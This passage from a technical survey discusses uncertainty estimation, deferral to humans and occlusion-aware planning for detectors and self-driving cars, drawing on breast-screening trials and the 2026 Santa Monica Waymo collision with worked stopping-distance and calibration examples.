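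*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the idea to aircraft, which need a box around the whole runway. The study introduced a stricter version of mean average precision that counts a box only if it overlaps the true one well and contains all of it. Two detectors from the widely used YOLO family scored 0.77% and 1.31%, apparently without any enlargement of their boxes, so almost none of those boxes contained the entire runway. The study then enlarged the boxes with a failure rate of $\alpha = 0.3$. The resulting 70% target is modest for landing an aircraft, but a stricter one would generally make the boxes larger and less precise.

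No interval helps when the detector has missed the object, because there is no box to enlarge. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) shows such failures and adds a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the detector reports at least as many boxes as there are objects in the image. This guarantee does not cover where the boxes are, so a detector that draws two boxes around one pedestrian and none around the pedestrian behind a van still satisfies it.

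### The costs of handing over

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, but in practice the harm from abstaining grows when many cases arrive together. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge of requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that an earthquake or a fire could leave hundreds of cars stuck.

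A queue can grow quickly. Ten people who each need 30 seconds per request can handle 20 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, 400 are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another 20 minutes.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the cost of handing over depend on how busy the experts are. In Chow's rule a higher $d$ lowers the threshold, so the system answers more cases itself when the queue is long. This makes sense for sorting parcels but is riskier for a car, because the event that fills the queue may also make the scenes unfamiliar. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. The company did not say how often staff had corrected a car at a dark traffic signal, and without that figure outsiders cannot judge whether fewer checks are safe.

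People also tire, which can reduce their accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of the work already done and sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases the person receives. Designers of a system that hands over 300 images in an afternoon should not assume that the person will be as accurate on the last image as on the first.

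A well-timed handover can still fail if the person makes a mistake. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and asked a remote agent in Michigan whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

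A single answer from a remote agent should not always decide what a car does. Suppose the car estimates a probability of 0.95 that there is a bus with active signals, but an agent who is right 95% of the time says there isn't. If their errors are independent, the car's odds of 19 to 1 in favour and the agent's odds of 19 to 1 against cancel out. The probability is then 0.5, which is far too high for the car to drive on. A designer could require a second opinion whenever the agent's answer contradicts a confident model and would lead to the riskier action.

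The opposite problem is that people defer to the machine. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without marks from an AI system. On scans where the system had marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With 30 readings per group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the drop among inexperienced readers is large.

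Abstention can reduce this problem, but people may misread a missing prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI system withheld its prediction for some conditions and left them to the clinician. This partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians also missed more conditions than they did without any AI, and so treated too few. They had confirmed beforehand that they understood a missing prediction did not indicate whether a condition was present, yet many apparently still took it as a sign that nothing was wrong. The effect appeared only in clinicians who were new to AI, which suggests that practice helps.

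When handing a case over to a person, it may also be better to hide the model's doubtful prediction. In an experiment reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people averaged 57.8 when they could see the model's prediction and 60.2 when they could not. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

Some cases leave no time to hand over to a person. In the Santa Monica collision, a pupil got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services after the collision. At that speed a car covers 7.6 metres every second, so it would travel 38 metres while waiting five seconds for an answer. When someone steps out from behind another vehicle, the car has to rely on a safe default, such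 as early braking, instead of a handover.

### Deferral in breast screening

Screening for breast cancer suits deferral much better, since nobody has to decide within seconds. Dense breast tissue can also hide a tumour in the image, which is similar to occlusion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test in everyday use, the PRAIM study, which included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. As usual in Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently.

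The software, made by the company Vara, gave each examination a score from 0 to 1 and used two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert, but only if the radiologist had already judged the examination clear. It offered no prediction for the remaining 42% or so. Holding back the alert until the radiologist has decided is a sensible guard against automation bias.

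| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for further tests per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The increase in cancers found was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). These rates are statistical estimates, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used it mainly for examinations tagged "normal" and read the suspicious ones in another program, which left more cancers in the group without AI. The raw rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so correcting for this doubles the difference. Several checks support the correction, including a test for an effect where there should be none, which found almost none, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

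The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them, changed their minds in 1,077 cases and found 204 cancers as a result. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how often they were right. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or about one in 7,700. The software missed at least that many. Radiologists may have overlooked others, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 on those without a prediction.

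More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm. The increase in invasive cancers alone was too small to rule out chance. The additional detections therefore do not yet prove that women benefit.

In PRAIM, at least two radiologists read every examination, so the study didn't test what happens when the software decides alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) tested this with 31,301 women in Spain. In the AI strategy, nobody read the examinations that the software rated low-risk. Every woman also had the standard double reading, which protected her from the software's mistakes and allowed a direct comparison. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.3 for standard reading.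 But it recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading on recalls. A screening programme has to weigh the reduced workload and the additional cancers found against the additional recalls.

Neither system used a separate estimate of uncertainty, but a Dutch team's model did, as RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports. The model decided alone only when the entropy of its prediction for the most suspicious region was low. The team set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The model decided 38% of the examinations alone, and the recall and cancer detection rates stayed about the same as with two radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it decided and 0.87 on those it passed on, so the entropy did separate easier cases from harder ones. Younger women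 with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. The test was retrospective, and no radiologist worked with the system.

Longer trials are needed to show whether earlier detection has later benefits. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard reading or to AI-supported screening, in which software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Over two years of follow-up, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 with standard reading, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. This rate is a better measure of benefit than earlier detection because it counts the cancers that screening missed.

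A decision threshold that works in one country may need adjusting in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how British researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 National Health Service sites without letting it influence care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

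## Designing the whole system to stay safe when recognition fails

A system can flag an image as doubtful only if something in the image gives it reason for doubt. A child standing completely behind a parked van leaves no trace in the camera image, so even a better detector would produce no box, label or confidence score for her. Safety engineers conclude that the car has to protect her through how it behaves near places its sensors cannot reach.

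Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, list three collisions involving hidden road users that Waymo reported between October 2023 and April 2024. A city bus hid a car at one San Francisco intersection, a delivery truck hid a cyclist at another, and an SUV in Phoenix hid a vehicle turning left. The injuries were minor. In 2023, Apple's test drivers also had to take over 11 times because something blocked the view of the car's sensors.

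### Stopping within the visible distance

To plan for people it cannot detect, a car marks the area hidden from its sensors. It then drives slowly enough to stop if somebody comes out of that area at a plausible speed.

Marking the hidden area is mostly geometry. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes how a car can do it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A neural network finds the objects around the car, and a program traces straight lines outwards from the sensor until they hit an object. Any free ground the lines don't reach counts as hidden.

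The assumed speed determines how soon a hidden person could be in the way. A child running at 3 m/s covers the metre between a parked van and a passing car in a third of a second. The car needs about that long just to start braking. If $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ the delay before it brakes and $a$ the strength of the braking, it stops within the distance

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and firm braking of 7 m/s², covers 2.3 metres before it brakes and 4.1 metres while braking, or 6.4 metres in all. The last column of the table gives the speed at which the car would hit a person who appears five metres ahead.

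| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed at 5 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mph | 2.8 m | No impact |
| 15 mph | 5.2 m | 4.0 mph |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | 9.9 mph |
| 25 mph | 12.3 m | 22.6 mph |

A car at 25 mph hits the person almost at full speed, because it uses up most of the five metres before the brakes engage. Solving the formula for $v$ gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within a distance $d$:

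$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{a^2 t_r^2 + 2ad} - a\,t_r$$

If a child could appear four metres ahead, the limit is about 12.7 mph.

Steering farther from a parked vehicle can bring a person hidden behind it into view from a greater distance. Suppose a child stands half a metre past the front corner of a parked van and half a metre back from the line of its side. A sensor passing 1.5 metres from the van detects her 1.5 metres before the corner, while one passing at three metres detects her three metres before it. Moving out also gives her farther to run before she reaches the car's path, but it may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic.

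Recognition still affects the delay before the car brakes. When the child begins to emerge, the camera records an arm or half a face, and detectors do badly on such images. At 17 mph, each extra tenth of a second the detector takes adds 0.76 metres to the stopping distance.

### Updating the hidden area

A car that treats each moment separately has to assume that a hidden area could contain anyone, anywhere. Nyberg and colleagues reduce this by keeping a record of who could be where. Let $S_t$ be all the states that other road users might be in at time $t$, whether or not the car can observe them. Let $R(S_t, \Delta t)$ be everything they could reach within the next $\Delta t$ seconds, and $V_{t+\Delta t}$ the states that would be in view by then. The new set of hidden possibilities is

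$$H_{t+\Delta t} = R(S_t, \Delta t) \setminus V_{t+\Delta t}$$

where the backslash means "without".

Suppose the car sees that the nearest 30 metres of a side street are empty, and then a bus blocks its view. If nobody on that street drives faster than 15 m/s, the nearest 15 metres must still be empty one second later. After two seconds, all 30 could be occupied. The formula also covers people the car has already detected. A cyclist who rides behind the bus remains in the set of hidden possibilities until the car has observed every place the cyclist could have reached.

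Their planner considers two kinds of future. In the optimistic one, visible road users behave as predicted and no hidden ones appear. The other covers everything that hidden road users could do within the rules. The car prepares for the optimistic future but always keeps a way to avoid a collision in the other. If it edges forward and the side street turns out to be empty, it has fewer possibilities to guard against and can speed up.

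A simpler design adds a safety filter, a separate program that checks each plan and replaces any unsafe plan with a fallback, usually braking. Nyberg and colleagues argue that this works badly if the planner doesn't account for the filter. The car then drives towards the bus at full speed, and the filter has to intervene late. Slowing from 25 to 10 mph takes gentle braking of about 1.7 m/s² over 30 metres, but nearly 6.6 m/s² over eight metres, which is close to an emergency stop.

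The claimed guarantee against collisions rests on strong assumptions. The car must correctly detect and track everything in its line of sight, which no real detector does. The hidden road users must follow the rules, so a child who runs out between two cars, away from any crossing, may fall outside the guarantee. The demonstration was a simulation, and the planner controlled only the car's speed.

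### The price of assuming the worst

A street lined with parked cars has a hiding place every few metres. Driving a kilometre of it takes 3.7 minutes at 10 mph, compared with 1.5 minutes at 25 mph. If somebody could step out one metre ahead of the bumper, the limit falls to about 5 mph, and at half a metre it falls to 3 mph. Wang and colleagues point out that if no risk is acceptable, a car may be unable to move until it has full information about the hidden area, which it often cannot get without moving.

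They therefore accept a small risk. Safety in their method means keeping a minimum distance from every pedestrian over a set period, and the car must achieve this with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. Let $\Psi$ be the estimated probability of staying safe, given what the car can currently observe. The car may only take actions for which

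$$\text{expected change in } \Psi \text{ per second} \;\ge\; -\eta\,\bigl(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 1%, a current $\Psi$ of 99.6% and $\eta = 0.5$, the car may do something that lowers $\Psi$ by at most 0.3 percentage points per second. Once $\Psi$ has fallen to 99%, no further decline is allowed, and below that the car must act to raise it.

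To estimate $\Psi$, a computer simulates many drives from the same position and speed, with pedestrians behaving at random. The simulated car brakes hard whenever a pedestrian comes into view, and $\Psi$ is the share of drives without a collision. Rare events are difficult to estimate this way. If the true risk is one in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 simulated drives contains no collision 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that their method balanced safety and progress better than several earlier methods in the CARLA driving simulator. That result depends on simulated pedestrians behaving like real ones.

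The probabilistic version helps most where hidden people are rare. Suppose the tolerance is a 0.1% risk of hitting a child per parked van. On an empty street at night, a child might run out from behind one van in 10,000, so the risk is within the tolerance at any speed. Outside a school in the morning, the figure might be one in 200, and the car has to slow down until it would hit no more than one in five of the children who run out. The car can therefore drive faster on the quiet street than near the school, but only if its software can correctly identify which street it is on.

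A tolerance that looks tiny for one car can allow many collisions across a fleet. If a child is behind one van in 10,000, cars on the empty street at night could have up to 100 collisions per million vans passed without the method ever requiring a car to slow down. A designer should therefore base the tolerance on the number of collisions acceptable across the whole fleet, and lower it as the fleet grows.

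### More sensors and more viewpoints

Lidar and radar fail in different conditions from cameras. Both work in the dark, and neither relies on a person's coat differing in colour from the wall behind it. If a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.04% of the time.

Sensors' misses are not independent when the same object blocks them all. Wang and colleagues note that most sensors cannot see through opaque objects. If each of two sensors misses 2% of people, and half of those misses occur because a van blocks both, then about 1% of people are missed by both sensors, roughly 25 times the share if the misses were independent. Adding a third sensor on the same roof would hardly reduce that share.

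Sensors in different places help more. A lidar on the front bumper reaches a gap between parked cars before one on the roof does, and a camera on a lamp post may have a direct view into it. In the robot tests by Li and colleagues, a second view from the wrist helped far more on occluded scenes than on clear ones. A bus with a clear view of the pavement could also report a child to the car behind it, but Wang and colleagues caution that such links cannot resolve every occlusion. There may be no equipped vehicle nearby, and messages take time. A running child moves 1.5 metres during a half-second delay.

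Tracking lets the car use its own earlier views of the street. A woman walking at 1.5 m/s takes more than three seconds to pass behind a five-metre van, so software that deletes an object one second after losing sight of it will delete her while she is still behind the van. Predicting that she will keep walking is better, but she may stop or turn back, so it is safer to keep every place she could have reached, as Nyberg and colleagues do. Discarding an object's history can be dangerous even when the object is in full view, as in the Uber crash in Tempe. Tracking does not protect a child who was already behind the van when the car turned into the street.

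### Monitors and safe stops

Some failures come from unfamiliar conditions, such as a dirty lens, smoke or a strange vehicle. An input monitor can check for these by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. When it finds something unusual, the car can slow down or stop. But the monitor gives no warning of the child behind the van, because an ordinary street with an ordinary van closely resembles the training images.

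Stopping safely is the last resort for a car without a driver. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering association. The car does all the driving within set areas and conditions, and it is expected to stop safely by itself when something fails. Whether a stop is safe depends on where it happens. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes clusters of Waymo cars that stood still at intersections during the San Francisco power cut.

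A fallback also needs a trigger. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because, according to NHTSA (2026), the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. In such a case the software detects no problem, so the car doesn't stop. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. Limiting where a system operates is crude, but it works even when the system cannot recognise the hazard, provided that someone has noticed it.

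These layers are less independent than they seem, because tracking, planning and the safety filter all use the same list of detected objects. If the detector misses a dark van, the map of hidden areas may show the space behind it as open road, and the planner and the filter will both allow a speed that is too high. The planner and the filter may also share an assumption about how fast a child can run. Engineers can find such dependencies by tracing one plausible error at a time through every layer to see which, if any, would still prevent harm.

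### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and turned left. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at the intersection. The girl got out of the fifth one and crossed quickly between it and the tall SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still hit her near its right headlight.

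She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The sky was clear and the road dry. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). An SUV had hidden her from view. NHTSA and Waymo say it was double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes it as queuing at a stop sign. The difference could affect how much warning the scene gave, since people often climb out of double-parked cars.

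Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the collision as evidence of a safety benefit. According to the company, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its "peer-reviewed model", Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so a collision at 14 mph would have involved more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes from Waymo alone.

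NHTSA opened an investigation five days later to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near the school during drop-off hours and children were about (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation covers how the car behaved before anyone could have detected the girl, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes the same objection. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he links Waymo's claim to a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which Waymo (2022) describes as a reference driver for testing how well its cars avoid crashes in urgent situations. The model measures what happens once the danger is visible. Koopman would compare the car with a careful, competent driver who slows down because a child might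 run out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Waymo's own figures imply that, with the same reaction and the same braking, the car would have stopped short of the girl if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17. For a given strength of braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph gives only 15² = 225. This result doesn't depend on how hard the car braked. The highest speed from which it would have stopped in time is about 15.9 mph.

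If the car took 0.3 seconds to start braking, and both it and the attentive driver braked at 7 m/s², then the girl appeared about 5.9 metres ahead. The driver, who would have hit her at 14 mph, would have started braking only 0.3 seconds later than the car did. The same person driving at 13 mph would have stopped in time. These calculations assume that she would have appeared at the same distance whatever the car's speed, but a slower car would have been farther back when she ran out. She had come from the car's left and was nearly past its right side, so a little more time might have let her get clear.

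Waymo's earlier research also suggests that slowing early is valuable. *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) reports that, in a simulation study, Waymo's software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing to let another vehicle turn. Among the conflicts that remained, the NIEON driver model prevented 62.5% of the crashes by braking or swerving. A model of reactions alone therefore leaves out much of what Waymo counts as safe driving.

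Whether 17 mph was careless is harder to judge. The car was well below the 25-mph limit at the point of impact, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, a local news report, infers that the car had probably broken the lower limit moments before. The NTSB has made no such finding, and the car could have reached 17 mph without speeding in the zone. If it began to react about six metres before the impact, it had about six metres after the zone ended to accelerate from 15 to 17 mph. That requires about 1 m/s², which is ordinary for a car pulling away from a stop sign. The speed may not show caution either, since it may just be what the car had reached by the time it reacted.

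The facts that would settle this are not public. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, how they detect children and groups of children, and how often each car had driven through a school zone. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026 still mentions NHTSA's investigation without giving a result. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

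Waymo's claim about reaction time doesn't answer NHTSA's question, though it may well be correct. A car can recognise a tall SUV, a line of waiting cars and a school at drop-off time, or look them up on a map, before any child is visible. Planning for hidden road users is meant for this situation, and by Waymo's own numbers, driving about 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision.

### Safety cases and three standards

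A developer who claims that a car handles hidden children safely should be able to show why. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Nyberg and colleagues note that the safety case for a self-driving car usually combines several arguments, each with its own data. For parked vans, part of it might look like this:

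| Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car maps hidden areas correctly | Comparison with surveyed streets | A van that the detector misses |
| It slows down enough beside them | Speed records from real streets | A child who runs faster than assumed |
| It reacts to an emerging child within 0.3 seconds | Track tests with moving dummies | A child of whom only an arm is visible |
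| It brakes at 7 m/s² | Brake tests | A wet or icy road |

A reviewer should spend the most time on the last column. If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², stopping from 10 mph takes 3.8 metres instead of 2.8. To stop within 2.8 metres, the car must slow to about 8 mph. Unless the car can detect that the road is slippery and slow down further, the safety case holds only for dry weather.

Three documents set out how to build such arguments for road vehicles. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A typical example is a working camera that cannot detect a child behind a van. To follow the standard, developers must identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as glare or an object blocking the view, and change the design or restrict the system's use until the risk is acceptable.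 They must also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the AI components themselves. Developers must derive safety requirements for each component from what the whole vehicle must do, and show that the training and test data suit those requirements. For example, a pedestrian detector might be required to find people at specified levels of occlusion, and the data would then have to include enough people at those levels. It also covers the analysis of possible errors, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

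UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, requires a complete safety case for a product that operates without a human driver. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires independent assessment and indicators that show, after release, whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. Koopman led the drafting of the first edition, and his criticism of Waymo follows a similar line.

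None of the three sets a maximum number of collisions or a speed for passing a parked van. Developers set such limits themselves and have to justify them. That is sensible for a technology used in many settings, but a company can follow the process and still choose limits that the public would reject. Outsiders can object only if they can read the company's justification, and the blank answers in Waymo's reply show how little of it they may see.

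A safety case can also go out of date, or turn out to have been wrong. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could pass school buses with flashing red lights, and it said a software update had already fixed every car by November. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after the update. Simply counting the buses passed illegally each week would have tested the claim within weeks. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

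## Whether uncertainty estimates hold when objects are hidden

A safety case may include the claim that a detector's confidence is well calibrated. If engineers checked this on a test set where most objects were in full view, the claim may still be false for partly hidden objects, for which abstention and cautious driving matter most.

### How an average hides a bad group

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9. It correctly classifies 95% of the 900 fully visible objects and 45% of the 100 partly hidden ones, or 900 of the 1,000 overall. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all the answers is therefore 0, even though confidence differs from accuracy by 0.05 for the visible objects and 0.45 for the partly hidden ones.

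If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining, Chow's rule accepts all 1,000 answers. For the hidden objects, the average penalty for answering is 0.55, more than five times the penalty for abstaining. The apparent calibration also depends on the mix of images. On a street where half the objects are partly hidden, the same classifier is right only 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.9, even though its accuracy on each kind of object hasn't changed.

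Conformal prediction can also meet its overall coverage target while performing poorly on hidden objects. If hidden objects make up a tenth of the images, and the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of the visible objects and 45% of the hidden ones, overall coverage is 90%. Coverage would also be 90% if the sets contained the right label for every visible object and missed it for every hidden one.

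No method can guarantee the same coverage for each individual image without further assumptions, but a guarantee for each group is possible. If $G$ is the occlusion level of a new image, the aim is

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid G = g\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every level } g$$

Engineers can make the coverage guarantee hold at each level of occlusion by computing a separate score limit from the calibration images at that level. This works because the ranking argument behind conformal prediction also applies within a group, but it requires enough calibration images at every level. The prediction sets will usually be larger for hidden objects, which is appropriate because those objects are harder to identify.

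### Calibrating by occlusion level

Engineers can also calibrate confidence separately for each level of occlusion, for instance with one temperature for visible objects and another for hidden ones. In the example, the ideal correction changes 0.9 to 0.95 for visible objects and to 0.45 for hidden ones. This also improves the ranking of answers by confidence, which a single correction for all images hardly does. Before the correction, all 1,000 answers had a confidence of 0.9, so no threshold could separate them. Afterwards, a threshold can pick out the 100 hidden objects, and handing these over removes 55 of the 100 errors.

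*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) makes a similar argument for detectors, using made-up data to illustrate how calibrating groups with different calibration errors improves detection. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* proposes a correction that uses a box's position and size as well as its confidence, because the calibration error grew towards the edges of the image. This may be partly because objects there are often cut off.

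A detector outputs the position and size of every box but not the occlusion level, which has to be estimated separately. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) describes a simple way to estimate it from the boxes and distances of all objects. A program draws the boxes from the farthest to the nearest, then measures how much of each box the nearer ones cover. If a person's box is 50 pixels wide and the box of a nearer van covers 30 of its pixel columns from top to bottom, the occlusion level is 60%.

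This requires a box around the whole person, including the hidden part. If the detector draws a box around only the visible part, the program may find no overlap and treat the person as fully visible. The program also misses any occluder that has no box, such as a hedge. Estimating the occlusion level from the image is no easier, since the multimodal models did poorly at that task in O-Bench.

Errors in the estimated level weaken the correction. Suppose a program mistakes 30 of the 100 hidden objects for visible ones and 45 of the 900 visible objects for hidden ones, and these errors don't depend on whether the classifier was right. Calibrating by estimated level then gives the "visible" group a confidence of about 0.93 and the "hidden" group about 0.65. The correction helps with the other 70 hidden objects, but the 30 mistaken for visible ones now have a higher confidence than before, although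 the classifier is right about only 45% of them.

### Detector confidence as the target disappears

A classifier that is calibrated on clear images stays calibrated on partly hidden objects only if its average confidence falls as much as its accuracy. Swin-B's accuracy on the full IRUO test set falls by nearly 30 points when more than half of the object is hidden, so its average confidence would have to fall by the same amount. A fixed temperature cannot produce this fall unless the raw scores also move closer together.

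*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested whether the confidence of three detectors falls at all when an object is hidden. In each scene, built in a robot simulator, a grocery item such as a milk carton stood behind a wall of 3 to 12 other food items. The simulator gave the exact number of the target's visible pixels, and the target counted as visible if there were at least 40. The table shows the results for Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever object the user names, with 75 scenes in each row.

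| Items in front | Target visible | Average confidence | Scenes in which the detector reported the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.39 | 97% |
| 9 | 67% | 0.39 | 95% |
| 12 | 12% | 0.40 | 92% |

The confidence did not change when the target disappeared. According to He, the detector responds to the presence of the category, so a similar item nearby keeps the confidence high. But even with three items in front, only 29% of Grounding DINO's confident boxes matched the target, because they tended to surround the whole cluster. Its constant confidence may therefore partly reflect a failure to single out the target even in plain view.

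The other two detectors, OWLv2 and SAM 3, always located the target when only three items were in front of it. With 12 items, their confidence fell from 0.12 to 0.04 for OWLv2 and from 0.25 to 0.05 for SAM 3, but none of their confident detections in those scenes matched the target. A threshold that kept 95% of the views in which the target was visible also made OWLv2 report it in 95% of the most heavily occluded scenes. The drop in confidence was therefore not reliable enough to show when the robot should look again.

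Confidence can also fall when nothing hides the object. In He's experiment, the items were arranged in a ring that left the target in view. As the ring grew, the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO reported the target fell from 100% to about 40%. Low confidence in a crowded scene may therefore be a sign of clutter rather than occlusion.

On real video, Grounding DINO's average confidence fell from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 when less than about a third of the object's usual area was visible. It still drew a box for the object in 99% of 138 such frames. Of those boxes, 94% missed the tracked object, so 0.53 is far too high as an estimate of the chance that a box is on the right object.

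The size of this gap is uncertain. The 138 frames come from only nine clips, and an object's visible area shrinks when it moves away as well as when it is hidden. Because each box was compared with the visible part alone, a box drawn correctly around the whole of a mostly hidden object could count as a miss. Confusion with similar objects can't be the full explanation, because the boxes also missed in 92% of the frames from clips with only one object of that kind.

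Changing the view helped much more than changing the threshold would have. Across 40 occluded scenes, the robot's software could locate the target in 5% of them from the fixed camera and in all of them after combining three selected views. The estimated position was within 10 cm of the true one in 58% of the scenes.

### Predicted uncertainty about the box

Some detectors also predict how far off their boxes may be, and this estimate responds to occlusion more consistently. For each box measurement, the network outputs a value and a typical error $\sigma$. If the actual error is $e$, training minimises

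$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

A small $\sigma$ increases the loss from large errors, and the logarithm penalises a needlessly large $\sigma$. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error. If the typical error is 2 pixels for visible people and 6 pixels for half-hidden ones, the network minimises its loss by predicting a $\sigma$ of 2 for visible people and 6 for half-hidden ones.

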